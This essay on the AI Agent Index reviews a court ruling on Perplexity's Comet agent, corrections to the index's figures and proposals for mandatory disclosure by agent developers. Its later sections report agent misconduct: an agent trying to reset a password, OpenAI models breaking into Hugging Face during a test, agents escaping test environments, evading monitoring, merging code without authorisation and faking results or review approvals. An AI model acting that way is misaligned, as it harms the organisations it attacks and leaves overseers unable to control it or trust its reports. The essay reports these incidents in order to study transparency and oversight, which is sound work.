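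Amazon won an order in March 2026 that barred Comet's assistant from customers' accounts while the case continued, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned it on August 4. The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under federal and Californian hacking laws (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

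On September 10 the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case is back in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), the complaint relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

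The August ruling concerned a temporary order. It didn't settle the case or decide who is responsible if Comet buys the wrong thing or leaks a password. But it did treat the user as the party entering the website, even though, according to Staufer and colleagues, the user can do little to intervene once Comet has started.

### What changed between February and May 2026

Staufer and colleagues released the paper in February 2026 and revised it in May. Both versions describe agents as of December 31, 2025, so the changes can't reflect anything developers did between February and May.

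| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Blank fields, of 1,350 | 198 | 227 |
| Blank safety fields, of 240 | 133 | 135 |
| Enterprise agents | 67 of 104 (64%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 25 of 40 (63%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat agents | 41 of 96 (43%) | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Agents with known incidents | 5 | 8 |

The table corrects an error in the February version, where a caption swapped the labels for browser and enterprise agents. The caption listed browser agents as the worst group, with 67 of 104 safety fields (64%) blank. But the five browser agents have only 40 safety fields in total, at eight each, while the 13 enterprise agents have 104. The 64% figure therefore applies to enterprise agents, which were already the worst group in February.

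Staufer and colleagues don't explain the other changes. The three agents added to the incident list are Claude Code, Manus and ServiceNow. The data may have included them from the start, because the chart of blanks by field still adds up to February's 133 and already shows eight agents with incidents. The revision also weakens the paper's statement that incidents were concentrated in browser agents. Only two of the eight affected agents are browser agents. That group still has a higher rate of affected agents than the others, but one more case in another group would narrow the gap.

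The rise from 198 to 227 blanks is harder to explain, since only two of the 29 extra blanks are in the safety fields. The May paper's chart of all the entries has 46 rows instead of 45 because known incidents appear twice, and counting that row twice could have added most of the extra blanks. The chart also uses one colour for "None" and "None found", so the total may mix confirmed absences with missing information. The safety total is better to cite because it hardly changed and its parts can be checked.

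### Why the two editions don't show a trend

The 2024 edition found published internal safety evaluations for 5 of 67 systems, or 7.5%. The 2025 edition found internal safety results for 5 of 30 agents, or 17%. The percentage more than doubled because the 2025 edition covered fewer systems, while the number with results was five in both editions.

The second edition changed most of the questions, dropped the academic projects, and favoured products from large or well-known companies. Those companies had published most of the safety testing recorded in the first edition, so including more of them would raise the percentage even if no developer had changed its behaviour.

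The same problem affects comparisons that make developers look worse. In the 2025 edition, 56% of safety fields were blank. The 2024 edition reported the share of systems with missing documents, not the share of blank fields, so the figures are not comparable.

Staufer and colleagues see poor transparency about safety and a growing rate of new releases in both editions. The finding on transparency is well supported, since both editions found little published testing despite their different samples. The evidence for a growing rate of releases is weaker. Twenty-four of the 30 agents came out or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025, but an index of products in use at the end of 2025 would miss older ones that had already disappeared. To measure a change in disclosure, researchers would need to answer the same questions about the same products at two dates, or at least about samples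 chosen by the same rules.

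## How the index is meant to inform policy, and what has followed

Casper and colleagues ended their paper on the 2024 edition with four proposals for policymakers: structured bug bounties, systematic testing, indices run by public bodies, and links to model registries. They gave each a single sentence and didn't say who would pay or whether developers would have to cooperate.

### How each proposal could use the index

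A structured bug bounty would pay outsiders to look for flaws in agents, as software companies already do for security bugs. Researchers could use the index to choose targets, because the cards list what each agent can do and whether anyone outside the company has tested it. This proposal is the closest to existing practice, since most agents in the 2025 edition already had a way to report vulnerabilities. But those programmes are for security flaws, and an agent can misbehave even when it has no such flaw. Magentic-One, for example, tried to reset an account's password and email textbook authors when nobody had attacked it. A bounty for agents would need to reward reports of such behaviour too.

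Governance bodies and academic labs would coordinate risk assessments to test agents systematically. The cards could serve as a rough test plan, since they record which actions an agent can take, when it asks for approval and how a user can stop it. Staufer and colleagues add that testers need to test an agent with the tools it has in deployment. That is hard for enterprise platforms, where every customer builds something different, so testers would probably have to agree on a few standard configurations.

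Regulators or standards bodies could also run an index themselves. Most developers didn't reply to the academic teams, but a regulator with legal powers could require answers. It could also ask the same questions every year to measure trends. A standards body without such powers might get no more replies than the academics did.

A model registry is an official list of AI models, with information about each. Casper and colleagues wanted to connect agent indices to registries so that agents would have unified reporting, common safety benchmarks and clearer accountability. If someone found a serious flaw in a GPT model, for example, officials could look up every registered agent that ran on it. The link between agent and model would be less exact for enterprise platforms that let customers choose among models.

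Casper and colleagues also suggested that policy focus on companies more than universities, on the United States more than other countries, and on coding and computer-use agents first. This advice is weaker than the four proposals because it depends on how they chose the 67 systems. A regulator who set priorities from counts of those systems could overlook customer-service agents, which deal with many members of the public.

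### The argument for mandatory disclosure

In the first edition, Casper and colleagues called disclosure mechanisms "a key first step" but didn't say they should be compulsory. Staufer and colleagues went further, concluding that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that "structured requirements may be needed". They also asked developers for system cards for agents, documentation of sandboxing, and policies on how agents behave on websites.

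The argument for a legal duty needs four premises, and the index supports some much better than others.

1. *Little safety information about deployed agents is public.* The index establishes this well, especially for test results.
2. *People outside the company need the information.* This is plausible for a business that is about to connect an agent to its customer database, or a website that has to decide whether to let one in. But nobody has measured whether buyers or regulators would decide differently if they had it.
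3. *Developers won't publish it unless they have to.* The evidence is mixed. Both editions found little published testing, and few companies took up the invitation to correct their entries. However, most of the products were new, and a few developers had published a good deal without any legal duty specific to agents.
4. *A legal duty would produce useful information at a reasonable cost.* The index contains no evidence on this. The Claude Code entry is a warning, because half of its safety fields refer to a document about a model. A loosely worded law could get the same result from every developer.

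The argument doesn't assume that developers who publish nothing have done no testing, and the index can't show that. Companies clearly hold relevant information that they don't publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, the research organisation METR studied non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including how they used their models internally, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

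Which law would help most depends on whether companies have already tested their agents. If a company has tested its agent but kept the results private, requiring it to publish them would help immediately and cost little. If it has run no tests, it could comply by stating that it has no results. Customers would learn something from that statement, but they would learn how the agent behaves only if the law also required testing.

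### Which company should report

A disclosure law would also have to specify who must report. This is simple when one company controls nearly everything, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, and much harder when a business assembles an agent on HubSpot's platform. Staufer and colleagues warn that when an agent depends on several companies, none of them bears clear responsibility, and that regulators and buyers may be falsely reassured by documents that cover only the model.

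A law that required only the model developer to report would miss the scaffolding, which contains many of the guardrails. If the duty fell only on the business deploying the agent, it would fall on the company least able to meet it, since that business may not employ anyone who could test an agent. The most workable rule is probably for each company to report on what it controls. The model developer would publish tests of the model, the platform would do the same for a standard agent with default settings, and the deploying business would state which tools it had connected and which actions needed approval.

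An opinion piece in Common Dreams proposes tying obligations to what an agent has permission to do, such as running code or starting transactions, because regulators can observe permissions more easily than a "human-level" performance threshold. This approach would suit agents and would use information that is already fairly easy to find, since developers disclose more about what their agents can do than about how they tested them.

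### Gaming, and whether the index is already a ranking

Casper and colleagues warned that developers could "game" an index like theirs by disclosing selectively, filling in the recorded fields with perfunctory statements and leaving out anything unflattering. Partly for this reason, they didn't score developers. Staufer and colleagues see a similar problem in current practice, where companies publish high-level safety frameworks but only some of the evidence needed to check them. They call this a weaker form of "safety-washing."

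Because the AI Agent Index doesn't score developers, they have less to gain from gaming it, but also less to gain from honest improvement. The Foundation Model Transparency Index does score developers. Its average score out of 100 rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when the researchers asked companies to submit reports and some disclosed information for the first time. In 2025 the average fell to 40, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scoring 14.

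Changes in the index may explain part of the fall, since the 2025 edition added new indicators and graded several companies for the first time. Still, the results give little reason to think that scores alone produce lasting openness. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 edition ranked in the middle. The researchers suggested that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have little incentive to lead.

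The AI Agent Index assigns no scores, but readers can still use it to rank agents. Staufer and colleagues name the agents with the most and the fewest safety fields filled in, and anyone can rank the rest by counting the blanks in their published chart. This informal score is easier to game than a designed one, because a passing reference to a model's system card counts as much as a detailed test of the agent. A formal score could give more credit for better evidence.

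### What has happened in policy

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, cited the index's first edition in *New Analysis of AI Agents Highlights a Serious Lack of Safety Oversight* and highlighted the edition's proposal for systematic testing. It reported that 19.4% of agent developers disclose safety policies, but that figure is the share of systems, and some developers had more than one. It described testing more carefully, saying that outsiders have little insight into "how (or if)" developers test most agents.

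Current disclosure law mostly applies to models. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the model. Most of this never becomes public. The Act's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include agents, but its duties for systems depend on how they are used. People must generally be told when they are dealing with an AI, and high-risk uses such as hiring will carry heavier duties once those rules apply. The Act has no general requirement to publish safety tests of a finished agent.

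California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The law does not require either document from a company like HubSpot, which builds agents on another company's models.

Members of the US Congress have proposed bills on both AI models and agents. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes two bills from July 2026 on models. One would let federal authorities halt them, and the other would require independent security audits of the most powerful. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two bills on agents. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want the standards agency NIST to write standards that help companies identify agents on their networks and the people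 behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal contractors would be under pressure to meet them. Senator Mark Warner's bill would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet agent vendors.

The agent bills address gaps in identification and third-party testing that Staufer and colleagues documented, but that doesn't show that the index influenced the bills. An incident in July 2026 is a more obvious cause, and there is no clear evidence that the index has changed any law.

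### The 2026 incidents and the limits of public documents

On July 11, 2026, an autonomous AI system attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ten days later, OpenAI announced that its models had carried out the attack during a test of their offensive cyber capabilities. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first confirmed case on public record of AI models breaking into an outside organisation's systems on their own from start to finish.

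No edition of the index would have covered these agents. The 2025 edition excludes internal tools, and OpenAI was running an internal evaluation. OpenAI was also among the companies that published the most about the safety of their products, so outsiders can infer little about what happens inside a company from a good disclosure record for its products. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues had argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that developers will deploy the most advanced future systems internally first. If so, an index of public products will tend to miss the most capable agents at any given time.

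Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI gave two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, six days of access to information about the attack, and the researchers published a 91-page report in August. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no legal obligation to make this much detail public.

Members of Congress had to write to OpenAI for more information. OpenAI answered one request by pointing to its own publications and the outside reviews, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Representative Casar. In September the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation.

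A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on agent attacks on September 30. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Hawley argued that developers should pay for damage their systems cause. Such liability would give companies a reason to test their agents even if they did not have to publish the results.

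METR's president testified that policymakers need factual information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The index, by contrast, mostly records what developers have written about their systems. By the time of the testimony, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR proposed that companies track such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with enough access to run the models and analyse training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

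The non-profit Transluce works in the opposite direction to the index, starting with traces that agents leave on the public internet and then trying to identify who ran them. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents doing ordinary data searches had tried to break into three public data sources when normal methods failed. The researchers saw no sign that the attempts succeeded. They linked two of the three to agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own, based on shared targets, tactics and timing.

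Investigators can't always attribute an agent's behaviour to a company. In a follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) could not confidently attribute failed attempts against Canada's national archive to OpenAI. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes two cases from October 2026 in which both the model and the operator are unknown. The index covers named companies but often lacks information about how their agents behave. In the 2025 edition, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. Wider signing would help link the behaviour Transluce investigates to the companies in the index, but only if developers also signed the requests of agents they run internally.

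Observing coding agents in everyday use can also reveal problems. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents misrepresenting their success, each in about 2% of them. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved it. These rates may not hold for other users or products, but a card can include such figures only if someone has measured and published them.

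Staufer and colleagues suggest that future work could cover internal agents, although their paper doesn't announce a third edition of the index. Public documents would not be enough to cover those agents. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but those summaries aren't public.
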